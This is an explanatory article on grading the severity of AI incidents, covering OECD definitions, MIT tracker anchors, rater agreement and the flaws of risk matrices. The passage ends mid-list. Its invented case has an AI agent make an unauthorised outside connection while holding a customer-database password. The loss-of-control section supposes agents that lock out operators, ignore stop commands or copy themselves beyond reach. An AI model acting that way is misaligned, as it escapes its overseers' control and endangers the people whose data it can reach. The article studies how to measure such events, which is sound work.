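# Graded severity scales for AI incidents and how their ratings change with new evidence

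## What an incident severity scale grades

An incident severity scale is a short list of ordered levels. Someone who learns of an event assigns it a level, which other people use to decide how much attention the event deserves and what to do about it. Nuclear regulators, health agencies and computer security teams have long used such scales. Work on scales for harm from artificial intelligence is newer, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the field still has no standard classification system. Anyone who builds one has to allow for thin early evidence, because people need the level soon after an event comes to light.

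In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent (a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself) update the company's software over a weekend. On Monday, an engineer finds in the network log that the agent was connected to a server outside the company for forty minutes on Saturday night. Nobody had authorised the connection. It was encrypted, so the log shows where it went and how long it lasted, but not what data passed through it. The machine running the agent also held the password to the customer database.

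If the agent copied customer records to that server, the event is an *AI incident*, meaning that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. If the agent only downloaded a public software package, no harm followed, but an agent with that password and an open route to the internet is still a *hazard*, an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet. If the agent tried to send the records and a firewall blocked the transfer, the event is a *near-miss*, one that could easily have become an incident but that a safeguard, a person or luck stopped. On Monday the engineer cannot tell which of these terms applies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need: the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident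 databases usually lack the sensitive part of this material, so outsiders who grade the event will know even less than the company does.

*Severity* is how bad the harm is, or would be if it occurred; *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines it as the magnitude or intensity of the negative impacts. *Likelihood* can mean the probability that some harm will occur or the probability that some account of a past event is true, and the two are easy to confuse. On Monday the company mostly needs the second. *Risk* combines likelihood and severity.

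The levels of a severity scale are *ordinal*. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, point out that labels such as minor, moderate and severe let analysts rank incidents without making unjustified assumptions about the distances between them. This rules out some ordinary arithmetic, such as averaging, because the result depends on which numbers label the levels. Suppose one company had two level-3 events in a year, and another had one at level 1 and one at level 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first company looks worse. But the labels 1, 2, 3, 10 express the same order as 1, 2, 3, 4, and with those the averages are 3 and 5.5, so the second company looks worse.

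### The OECD's terms

Several later schemes start from the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual harm from potential harm. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: harm to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is defined by the same four kinds of harm, but it only "could plausibly lead" to them.

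A *serious incident* meets a higher threshold within one of the four kinds, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Every disaster is therefore also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident.

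Potential harm has only two grades, hazard and serious hazard. Serious hazard covers everything from one plausible death to a plausible disaster, so a fault that might kill one hospital patient gets the same label as one that might overwhelm a whole country's emergency services.

Perset and Aranda also give no thresholds for "serious". They call the judgement highly dependent on context and let each jurisdiction define the term, so two countries can label the same event differently and both apply the definition correctly. They add that a series of smaller incidents can together amount to a serious one.

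Definitions differ on whether a near-miss is a hazard or an incident. Perset and Aranda class near-misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near-misses as incidents and reserves "hazard" for a condition of the system that exists before any event. So if the firewall stopped the agent's transfer, the company had a hazard by the OECD's definition and an incident by the other two. Anyone comparing counts from different bodies first has to check how each one classifies near-misses. Because the database accepts "alleged" harm, an editor can also record an event like the one in the invented case before anyone has established harm.

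The OECD's terms work less well as options in a single field on a form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a report with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is severity, with the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". A reader will easily take this list for a ranking, although the form does not call it one. Read that way, a serious hazard that could have killed a hundred people ranks below an incident in which a delivery robot scratched a car. The annex to the 2024 paper had listed "materialisation", or whether the harm has happened, as a dimension separate from the level of severity, although its sample severity levels also included "hazard". None of the named options fits the case of an engineer who does not yet know whether there was any harm.

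### Four things a level can describe

People use the word "level" for at least four different quantities:

- the harm that one event caused
- the harm that the event could have caused
- the stage that a whole type of incident has reached
- the response now in force

The harm an incident caused can be much less severe than the harm it could have caused. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure for deciding which incidents need international attention on ten cases. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the keys that let software act in an account's name. On a five-level scale, the paper rated the realised harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm, had someone exploited the access,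 at 4 to 5. Both ratings are correct, so reporting only "level 3" or "level 5" would leave out one of them.

The stage of an incident type describes many events together, just as a pandemic phase describes the spread of a disease rather than how ill any one patient is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies ideas from disease surveillance to AI. The evidence for a stage comes from incident counts, which are weak. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes AI harms as systematically underreported, so even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm.

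The response in force is a decision, and severity is only one of its inputs. Gomez and colleagues separate severity from response, using a procedure that ends in one of three outcomes: "escalate" when an event needs international coordination, "alert" when sharing information or lending capacity is enough, and "discard" when it needs no international response. Under this procedure, the Moltbook exposure was an "alert". An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the Indian authorities broke up, was a "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in it. The "discard" outcome is not a severity level and does not mean that the plot was trivial.

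In the invented case, all four can differ at noon on Monday and can change separately afterwards. Suppose the company uses five levels of harm, from 1 (none or negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and its investigators have recovered the agent's logs by Friday.

| What the level describes | Monday | Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm the event caused | Level 1, because nobody has established any harm | Level 1, because the logs show a download of a public package and nothing else |
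| Harm it could have caused | Level 4, because the agent could reach the customer database | Level 4, because the password worked and the route was open |
| Stage of this type of event | Isolated: one other company has reported the same behaviour | Recurring: five more companies have found it in their own logs |
| Response in force | The company has cut all its agents off from the internet | Most agents are back online, and those near customer data are still offline |

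The level of harm is 1 on both days, but Monday's rating reflected a lack of information, while Friday's was based on a finding. The recovered logs do not change the potential harm, since the password and the open route remain as they were. The stage of the type rose because other companies investigated, and the company relaxed its response that same week because it learned what its own agent had done, so the two changes are consistent.

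### A new rating or a new scale

A published level can change for two unrelated reasons. The company may learn more about what happened on Saturday night and move the event from level 1 to level 3, which is a *re-rating*. Or it may learn nothing new but change the scale, so that any exposed password counts as level 3 from now on.

Both kinds of change occur in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an automated tracker of news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models label each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then label each news article about it, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If an event is first labelled an incident but two of its three articles are labelled hazards, it becomes a hazard. This re-rating may reflect the wording of the press more than any new fact.

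The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be listed as a separate event. Models also generate the severity rating only once, when the event enters the monitor. If the company in the invented case published its findings two weeks later, they would probably appear as a new event, and the original would keep its first grade. A system that can re-rate incidents can therefore still miss the most important evidence if it arrives late.

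Labels can also change because the classification method changes. In November 2024, the OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with its present method, and it has since been re-annotating earlier entries to match. A label that changes in this process reflects the new method, not new evidence about the event. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* gives one reason for building an automated tool as the ability to apply a new or updated taxonomy to incidents that people had classified under an older one.

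Sidhu and colleagues list revision among the field's open problems because most incidents would now fall under "other" in a set of categories that predates the current generation of language models, while constant revision means one year's records can't be compared with the next year's. If a body revises its scale and then reports twice as many level-3 events, the revision may account for the entire increase. Readers can tell only if each grade is labeled with the version of the scale used to assign it.

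### Two errors, and why one number leads to both

*False reassurance* occurs when a low grade, or no grade, leads people to do less than the evidence warrants. *Premature alarm* occurs when a high grade leads them to do more than it warrants. Both are judged by the evidence available at the time, so the company may have been right to disconnect its agents on Monday even if Friday's logs turn out clean.

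A single number makes both errors likely, partly because it can't express uncertainty. Suppose that on Monday the security team gives an 80% chance to the harmless download (level 1), 15% to a leak of internal test data (level 2) and 5% to a theft of customer records (level 4). The most probable level is 1, and the worst level with any real chance is 4. The weighted average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.3, but an average has no meaning on an ordinal scale, and most people would round it to 1 anyway. Publishing 1 would give other firms that run the same agent little reason to check their logs, while publishing 4 would lead customers to react to a theft that the team thinks has only a 5% chance of having happened.

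A reader also has to guess what the number measures. A 1 that means "no harm established so far" looks the same as a 1 that means "no danger". Headlines will report a 4 for potential harm as a severe breach.

A severity scale also has to cover many kinds of harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a dataset of 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 version that Giudici and colleagues used, rates each incident separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm of each of ten kinds, which makes thirty ratings per incident. Anyone combining these into a single grade has to decide how much lost privacy equals a broken leg. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their scale contains such judgements, and add that thresholds accommodate deaths and property damage more easily than diffuse or cumulative harms. A single grade is therefore more likely to be too low for diffuse harms.

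A single number is quick to read, which matters because operators sorting a long queue of alerts don't have time to use a scale with thirty ratings for each one. A scale could also use two ratings. On Monday the company could write "harm established so far: level 1; harm possible: level 4; next review on Wednesday". An operator can read that in a few seconds and is unlikely to confuse the two figures.

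## How the levels of AI harm are defined

The company in the invented case used five levels, from "none or negligible" to "catastrophic", but people can apply these labels differently. If the agent had copied 5,000 customer records, one engineer might call that severe, and another might call it minor because the records held no passwords. To reduce such disagreement, scale designers write an *anchor* for each level, a short description of what must have happened for an event to be rated at that level.

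Some definitions only restate the level's name. In the Australian government's *Risk consequence guidance table*, the entry for "insignificant" harm to the accessibility of public services opens with "insignificant compromises to accessibility or inclusivity of services". This doesn't help two officials who disagree about what counts as insignificant. The entry also mentions brief inconvenience with no actual barrier to access, which they could check. A number is even easier to check, provided someone can count what it measures.

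### The MIT scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels. Ten categories come from an older taxonomy: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, harm to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The lowest level, "negligible", also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a level 1 for privacy may mean only that no report mentioned privacy.

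The ten older categories go back to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An early CSET scale in the AI Incident Database gave each incident one overall grade. "Moderate" covered both injuries and near-injuries, so the grade couldn't show whether anyone had been hurt. CSET later separated harm that had occurred from harm that might occur, but its *Adding structure to AI Harm* listed severity as a future feature. Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker's classification tool, then built a severity scale on CSET's categories, with criteria that raters could quantify.

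Mylius's first scale ran from 0 to 10. The AI Incident Tracker's *June 2025 Update* (2025) replaced it with levels 1 to 5 and reworded the definitions to remove ambiguities. Mylius also changed how the tool processed reports and reclassified every incident that the old version had graded. This kept the dataset internally consistent, but nobody can compare a score from May 2025 with one from July.

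MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, published a full table of anchors for a survey of experts, adapting the work of CSET and Mylius. It covers the ten older categories. These are the anchors for three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
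| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
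| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

With this table, the two engineers no longer have to argue about what "severe" means, because a theft of 900 customers' identifiable records is level 2 for privacy and a theft of 5,000 is level 3.

A loss of $50 billion has no level in the table, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. "Casualties" normally includes the injured, but severe injuries without deaths are at level 2, so at level 3 it presumably means deaths. The bands also differ a lot in width. An accident that kills 150 people and a disaster that kills 900,000 are both level 4 for physical harm, while the first death moves an event from level 2 to level 3.

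### The same anchors applied to the future

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that used these anchors. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points across the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

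That result depends heavily on the anchors. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Experts were instructed to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible, so an expert could give "catastrophic" a high probability without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on the harms that were easiest to quantify, and that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line.

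They also doubt that anchors at the same level are equally bad. For example, level 5 includes both authoritarian lock-in and a million deaths, but they suggest that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. When Mylius described his scale for the AI Incident Database, he meant each level only as a relative measure within its own category. The survey's instruction to take the highest level across categories makes sense only if the levels are roughly equivalent, which Mylius had not claimed.

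One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but no column covered harm to an AI system. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about this framing, and Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main figure.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses six Harm Severity Levels instead of five. Its method comes from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate how a failure could develop before it happens. An assessor traces a path from something an AI system can do, such as finding security flaws, to a harm such as a long power cut. The assessor then assigns that outcome a severity band and a likelihood band, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each. The bands are coarse, on the scale of orders of magnitude, because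 there is little or no data on rare and novel events.

A grade on one of these scales does not convert into a grade on the other. The scales differ by one level, and they are applied to different things. An assessor using the six-level scale grades a scenario that the system might cause, while the tracker's classifier grades harm in reports of past events.

### Loss of control

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In July 2025 they found that governments had no common framework for analysing such events, and that AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when an event should trigger an emergency response.

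The MIT categories don't fill this gap, because they describe consequences. If the agent in the invented case had locked its operators out for a day and damaged nothing, the event would get level 1 in every column of the anchor table, even though most people would find it alarming.

Gomez and colleagues deal with this by not using levels. In their procedure, any loss of developer control leads to escalation, whether or not harm has followed. This avoids a falsely low grade, but the result is the same for an agent that ignores a stop command for one minute and an agent that has copied itself to servers nobody can find.

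Grading these two cases differently requires some quantity other than harm, and reversibility is a plausible one. Gomez and colleagues assess whether damage is permanent by asking in turn whether people can contain the system, restore control over it, restore the technical systems it changed, and restore the state of society. They use these questions to decide on escalation, but a designer could turn them into levels, with the grade rising at each step that people can no longer take. Control over resources is a second candidate, since Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over them before anyone detects the risk. An agent with stolen computing power would then rank above one without it.

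### Ranking, counting and averaging

Besides ranking events, an analyst can count how many fall at each ordinal level and find the median. In the June 2026 tracker data that Giudici and colleagues used, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are at level 1 for direct financial harm and 10 are at level 5. The median is therefore 1, the lowest ordinary level, and it would stay at that level if someone renumbered the scale.

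Ratios between level numbers don't measure how much worse one harm is than another. In the anchor table, a level-4 financial loss is at least 100 times as large as a level-2 loss and can be a million times as large, so it would be wrong to call it "twice as bad".

The probabilities Saeri and colleagues report for each severity level are more useful than their mean severity scores, which produce a neat ranking but can hide differences in the chance of catastrophic harm. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing each other) both have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the panel gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges around those two figures overlap, so the difference may not be real, but a reader who saw only the means would have no reason to ask about it.

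For each harm category, Giudici and colleagues count incidents in a table with five rows, one per level, and three columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels, using a version of the Gini index, which is commonly used to measure income inequality. The Lorenz zonoid in the paper's title is the geometric shape behind this calculation, a many-dimensional version of the curve economists draw to show inequality. The calculation doesn't treat the labels 1 to 5 as quantities, so renumbering the levels wouldn't change the result.

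This removes the false arithmetic, but the index no longer measures severity. It measures only how concentrated the counts are, so it would have the same value if every incident moved from level 1 to level 5. By its formula, a category whose incidents all had the same level in all three columns would score 0.462. Environmental harm ranks first, with 0.461, because there has been almost no such harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* page lists only one incident above level 1 for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues warn that high values do not indicate greater severity.

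A second score, AIH, shows how far each category leans towards the upper levels. For direct harm, it ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last, which is much closer to what a reader would expect. But *AI Harmonics*, which introduced the score, describes it as a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks. Averaging ranks treats every step up the scale as the same size, so some of the assumption about equal distances seems to return.

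### How far raters agree

Two people can read the same anchor and still choose different levels. *AI Harmonics* cites earlier work in which curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information.

The tracker's grades come from a language model. In the April 2025 version that Mylius described, the model first summarised an incident's reports and listed the harms. In a second request, it rated the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The model wrote a short justification for every decision so that readers could see where it went wrong.

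Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that a few were much further off. Differences were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones, which is some evidence that numerical anchors help. The 20% figure predates the change of scale in June 2025. Two points was a fifth of the range on the old scale, but on a five-level scale it separates a minor harm from a severe one, so the figure doesn't carry over.

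The MIT AI Incident Tracker now reports that the classifier agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The figures are due in a forthcoming article, and until they appear, it's hard to know how reassuring this is. If two experts often disagree, a model with the same level of agreement will often be wrong too. Measuring agreement also can't reveal mistakes that come from the reports, since the experts and the model both rely on them.

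Published checks on human raters are also modest. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 child-related AI incidents, and its coders compared their labels on a random sample of 150. Before discussion, their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and on whether to flag an incident as a worst case, which is the label closest to a severity grade.

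The study used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters a lot for severity data. For direct financial harm, level 1 accounts for 78% of incidents. Two raters who assigned levels at random but each gave level 1 that often would both choose it for 61% of incidents, so a raw agreement rate of 65% would mean very little.

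Errors also distort the counts most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. If the model wrongly moved one in a hundred of the 1,166 level-1 incidents to level 5, it would add about twelve to the ten already there. By the anchors in the table above, each of those ten should have cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker uses lower bands for money than the survey did, or some of the grades are wrong. Broad comparisons are probably safer. In *AI Harmonics*, the ranking of harm categories in a different incident database stayed the same when the researchers added noise to the annotations.

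### The Grok images and other harms that the anchors miss

Thousands of users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, independently made sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues, citing the organisation AI Forensics, put the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. They graded the episode against written, quantified anchors, and it did not get above level 3 in any category, although regulators clearly treated it as severe.

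The survey's anchor table helps explain how this can happen. The physical harm rating may stay low because nobody needs to have died. The privacy rating is based on the number of people whose identifiable data leaked, a measure that doesn't fit fabricated images well. In the column for malicious content, level 3 includes targeted harassment affecting thousands, while level 4 begins with "large-scale coordinated attacks". The users were not coordinated, so their actions would not have fit that description even if they had made a million more images. A rater could perhaps argue for level 4 under human rights, where the anchor is systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands of people or more, but would first need to know how many people the images showed.

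Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots was the second case in which Gomez and colleagues found no category above level 3. OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 weekly users of ChatGPT showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, and there were reports of hospitalisations and deaths. The 500,000 figure doesn't show how many of these users the chatbot made worse. But even with perfect data, a rater would have had trouble, because the scale had no anchors for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, the main harms in the two cases.

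The tracker's newer categories close part of this gap by giving psychological harm its own column, though loss of dignity still has none. These categories seem to have come after the stress test, since the June 2026 data still had ten categories.

Adding another column does not help when harm is spread over several categories. Both cases scored level 3 in more than one category, and the scale has no rule for combining those scores. A designer could write one, such as "level 3 in three categories counts as level 4 overall", but would have to defend it as a judgement about harm. It is safer to count such incidents, as the MIT AI Incident Tracker does on its *High Severity Multiple Categories* page. The page tracks incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories, and their number almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. That count would include an episode like the Grok one without anyone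 having to combine its grades.

Harm spread over many events is harder to grade. Gomez and colleagues rated a single Grok image at level 2 or 3 and the whole pattern, across millions of images, at 4 to 5. The higher rating appears to be their judgement of the total, since their highest grade in any single category was 3. The tracker's team states that its scale applies to individual incidents and does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Wisakanto and colleagues include this build-up in their method, calling it "accrual", and ask assessors to consider how small harms add up as more people use a system. An assessor can do this for a scenario, but usually not for a news report about one image.

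The result also depends on what a database counts as one incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Together, these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six described individual people, while three were composite accounts that drew on statements such as OpenAI's. Counting entries by severity level gives such a composite account the same weight as one person's suicide attempt.

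Gomez and colleagues note that the anchors also omit who the victim was. The law treats a fake sexual image of a child differently from one of an adult, and a chatbot that agrees with a delusion is more dangerous to a user who already has psychosis. They propose adjusting the severity grade for the vulnerability of the people affected. The tracker's new category for child sexual exploitation and abuse does this for one group and one type of harm.

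## How likelihood and impact are combined into one grade

On Monday, the security team in the invented case thought a theft of customer records would be serious and put the chance that it had happened at 5%. A harm anchor can grade the theft but doesn't account for the 5%. The usual tool for combining likelihood and impact is a *risk matrix*, a table that assigns a grade to each pair of likelihood and impact bands. Weather services use matrices to choose warning levels, and the Torino scale for asteroids similarly combines the chance of a collision with its energy. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a critical paper, attributes the popularity of matrices to their simplicity, traffic-light colours and reputation as the best choice when there is little or no data.

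### Building a matrix

The designer first divides each axis into bands. Probabilities and losses can both vary by factors of thousands, so the bands usually grow by a constant factor, which makes the axes logarithmic. Suppose the company uses a factor of ten and numbers the bands on each axis 0, 1 and 2. A common way to grade each of the nine resulting cells is to add its two band numbers and set cut-offs on the sum. In this example, a sum of 0 or 1 is low, 2 or 3 is medium, and 4 is high.

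| Likelihood | Loss under $1 million (0) | Loss of $1–10 million (1) | Loss of $10–100 million (2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–100% (2) | 2, medium | 3, medium | 4, high |
| 1–10% (1) | 1, low | 2, medium | 3, medium |
| Under 1% (0) | 0, low | 1, low | 2, medium |

If the theft would cost $20 million, a 5% chance of it scores 1 + 2 = 3, which is medium. The harmless download has an 80% chance and would cost perhaps $50,000 in staff time to investigate, so it scores 2 + 0 = 2, which is also medium. The two get the same grade even though the expected loss (probability times loss) is $1 million for the theft and $40,000 for the download, a 25-fold difference.

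Adding band numbers works as well as it does because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

Except for the bottom bands, which extend down to zero, each band number is a logarithm rounded down to a whole step, plus a constant. The sum is roughly the logarithm of the expected loss, but rounding can lose almost one step on each axis. In bands 1 and 2, a sum of 3 covers expected losses from $100,000 to $10 million, and a sum of 4 covers $1 million to $100 million. Because these ranges overlap, the matrix can rank a risk above one with a larger expected loss.

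For example, a 99% chance of losing $9.9 million falls in likelihood band 2 and loss band 1, so it scores 3. A 10.1% chance of losing $10.1 million falls in band 2 on both axes, so it scores 4. The expected loss is about $9.8 million for the first risk and $1.02 million for the second, so the risk with the higher grade has about a tenth of the expected loss. The two possible losses are almost the same size, so a strong aversion to large losses doesn't justify this ranking, though it might reasonably justify ranking some other risks higher than their expected losses would.

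When both risks fall in bands 1 and 2 on each axis, a sum of 4 means an expected loss of at least $1 million and a sum of 2 means less than that, so two risks whose sums differ by two steps are in the right order. Narrower bands would reduce the remaining error. If each band spanned a factor of two, a risk with a lower sum would have less than twice the expected loss of one with a higher sum, whereas now it can have almost ten times as much. But the company would need to know whether the chance of theft was nearer 3% or 6%, which it doesn't know on Monday.

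The bottom bands have no such limit, because they extend down to zero. An 80% chance of losing $50, an expected loss of $40, scores 2, while a 9% chance of losing $900,000, an expected loss of $81,000, scores 1.

Some organisations multiply the band numbers instead of adding them, which is a mistake on logarithmic axes. In a five-by-five matrix whose bands are numbered 1 to 5 and each span a tenfold range, the cell at likelihood 1 and impact 5 covers the same range of expected losses as the cell at likelihood 3 and impact 3. Both sums are 6, but the products are 5 and 9, so multiplying wrongly ranks the rare disaster well below the moderate risk.

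Published matrices often have worse problems than this. *Risk management*, an article in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, covers a review of papers that used risk matrices. Most of the papers had inconsistently coloured cells, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. According to the article, there is no scientific method for choosing the bands, and many practitioners just use the ones in their company's best-practice documents.

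### Cox's conditions

The best-known critic of risk matrices is the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox asked when the colours of a matrix agree with the underlying quantitative risk, and set out three conditions:

- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a small increase in likelihood and impact can't move a risk straight from green to red.
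- *Consistent colouring*: as far as possible, risks of equal size have the same colour.

These requirements exclude many ordinary designs. Under weak consistency, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Expected loss rises along the shared edge, so a point just inside the red cell at the low end has a lower expected loss than a point just inside the green cell at the high end.

A matrix with only two bands on each axis cannot satisfy betweenness. Suppose the company's matrix had only the bands numbered 1 and 2, with green for the lowest cell and red for the highest. A 9.9% chance of losing $9.9 million would be green, and a 10.1% chance of losing $10.1 million would be red, although the expected loss is only 4% higher.

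Cox's main theorem concerns matrices whose axes run from zero to a fixed maximum. If such a matrix meets all three conditions, every cell in its lowest likelihood band and its lowest impact band must be green, and the next band up on each axis cannot contain any red. The company's matrix breaks this rule in its top-left and bottom-right corners, which it grades "medium". Neither corner can contain an expected loss above $1 million, where the "high" cell begins. If the company regraded both corners as low, the matrix would meet Cox's conditions, and the harmless download would no longer have the same grade as the theft.

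But a 0.9% chance of losing almost $100 million would then also get the lowest grade. This is a problem for AI because much of the worry is about unlikely catastrophes. The problem is worse if the top impact band has no upper limit, like the catastrophic level in the MIT anchors. The bottom right cell would then contain both a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million (an expected loss of $10) and a 0.9% chance of losing $1 trillion (an expected loss of $9 billion), and no single colour suits both. A designer who cares about such risks needs more bands at the rare end of the likelihood axis and the severe end of the impact axis.

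Even matrices without obvious faults are imprecise. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Most other pairs share a grade or have grades whose ranges of risk overlap.

A matrix can also rank risks less accurately than a coin toss when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier events tend to be less harmful. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits its axes at 50% and $50 million. It grades a risk low if it falls below both thresholds, high if it falls above both, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that for every risk a company faces, the percentage chance and the loss in millions add up to 75. A 30% chance of losing $45 million is graded low, with an expected loss of $13.5 million. A 70% chance of losing $5 million and a 5% chance of losing $70 million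 are both graded medium, though each has an expected loss of only $3.5 million. Every low-graded risk the company faces has an expected loss above $12.5 million, and no medium-graded one does, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two grades wrong.

This example is extreme because all the risks lie on one line. But Eight to Late (2009), a blog that worked through Cox's paper, points out that negative correlations are quite common, since many situations mix frequent small harms with rare large ones. AI incidents seem to follow the same pattern, since most in the tracker data described earlier were at the lowest level for direct financial harm and very few were at the highest.

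### What matrices are still good for

Defenders of the matrix mostly don't dispute the mathematics. Talbot (2018), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts that matrices have many limitations and can produce misleading ratings when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He argues that they keep a workshop on track and help it reach a timely result. They also bring some consistency to its priorities and direct decision-makers to the worst risks first. Discussing where a risk belongs is sometimes more useful than the rating.

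That is a fair description of Monday morning at the company. Nobody there can say whether the chance of theft is 4% or 7%, but arguing about which band it belongs in would at least reveal each engineer's assumptions. The defence is weaker for other uses. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists several, including justifying a proposal and reassessing a risk to show that a safety measure has worked. A matrix is poor at the last of these because a measure that cuts a risk from 80% to 40% leaves it in the same likelihood band, while one that cuts it from 10.1% to 9.9% lowers the grade.

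*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, which found that a matrix did not always communicate risk better than plain text. Readers understood a matrix with nonlinear scales better when its labels were also nonlinear, such as 1, 10, 100 instead of 1, 2, 3. There was weaker evidence that drawing the cells larger as the scale rises also helps. Labels of 1, 2, 3 make the steps look even on a scale where each step is ten times the last, which may explain why some readers underestimate the top of the matrix.

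These experiments tested how people read a matrix, not whether organisations that use one make better decisions. In 2008, Cox had found little rigorous research on the latter question. A matrix is probably good enough for sorting a queue of AI incident reports, because confusing neighbouring grades usually does little harm if someone looks at both reports anyway. To choose between two expensive responses, a team should go back to the estimated probabilities and losses, which it can only do if it wrote them down beside the grade.

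### Weighted sums

Once an event has happened, a scale can combine several measures of impact and leave likelihood out. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre does roughly this. It ranks cyber incidents from 1 to 5 using factors such as the number of people affected and the financial impact (IT Brew, 2025).

The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes, combines eight factors:

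- functional impact, or how far the incident disrupts services
- observed activity, or how far the attack has progressed
- location of the activity, from the edge of a network to its safety systems
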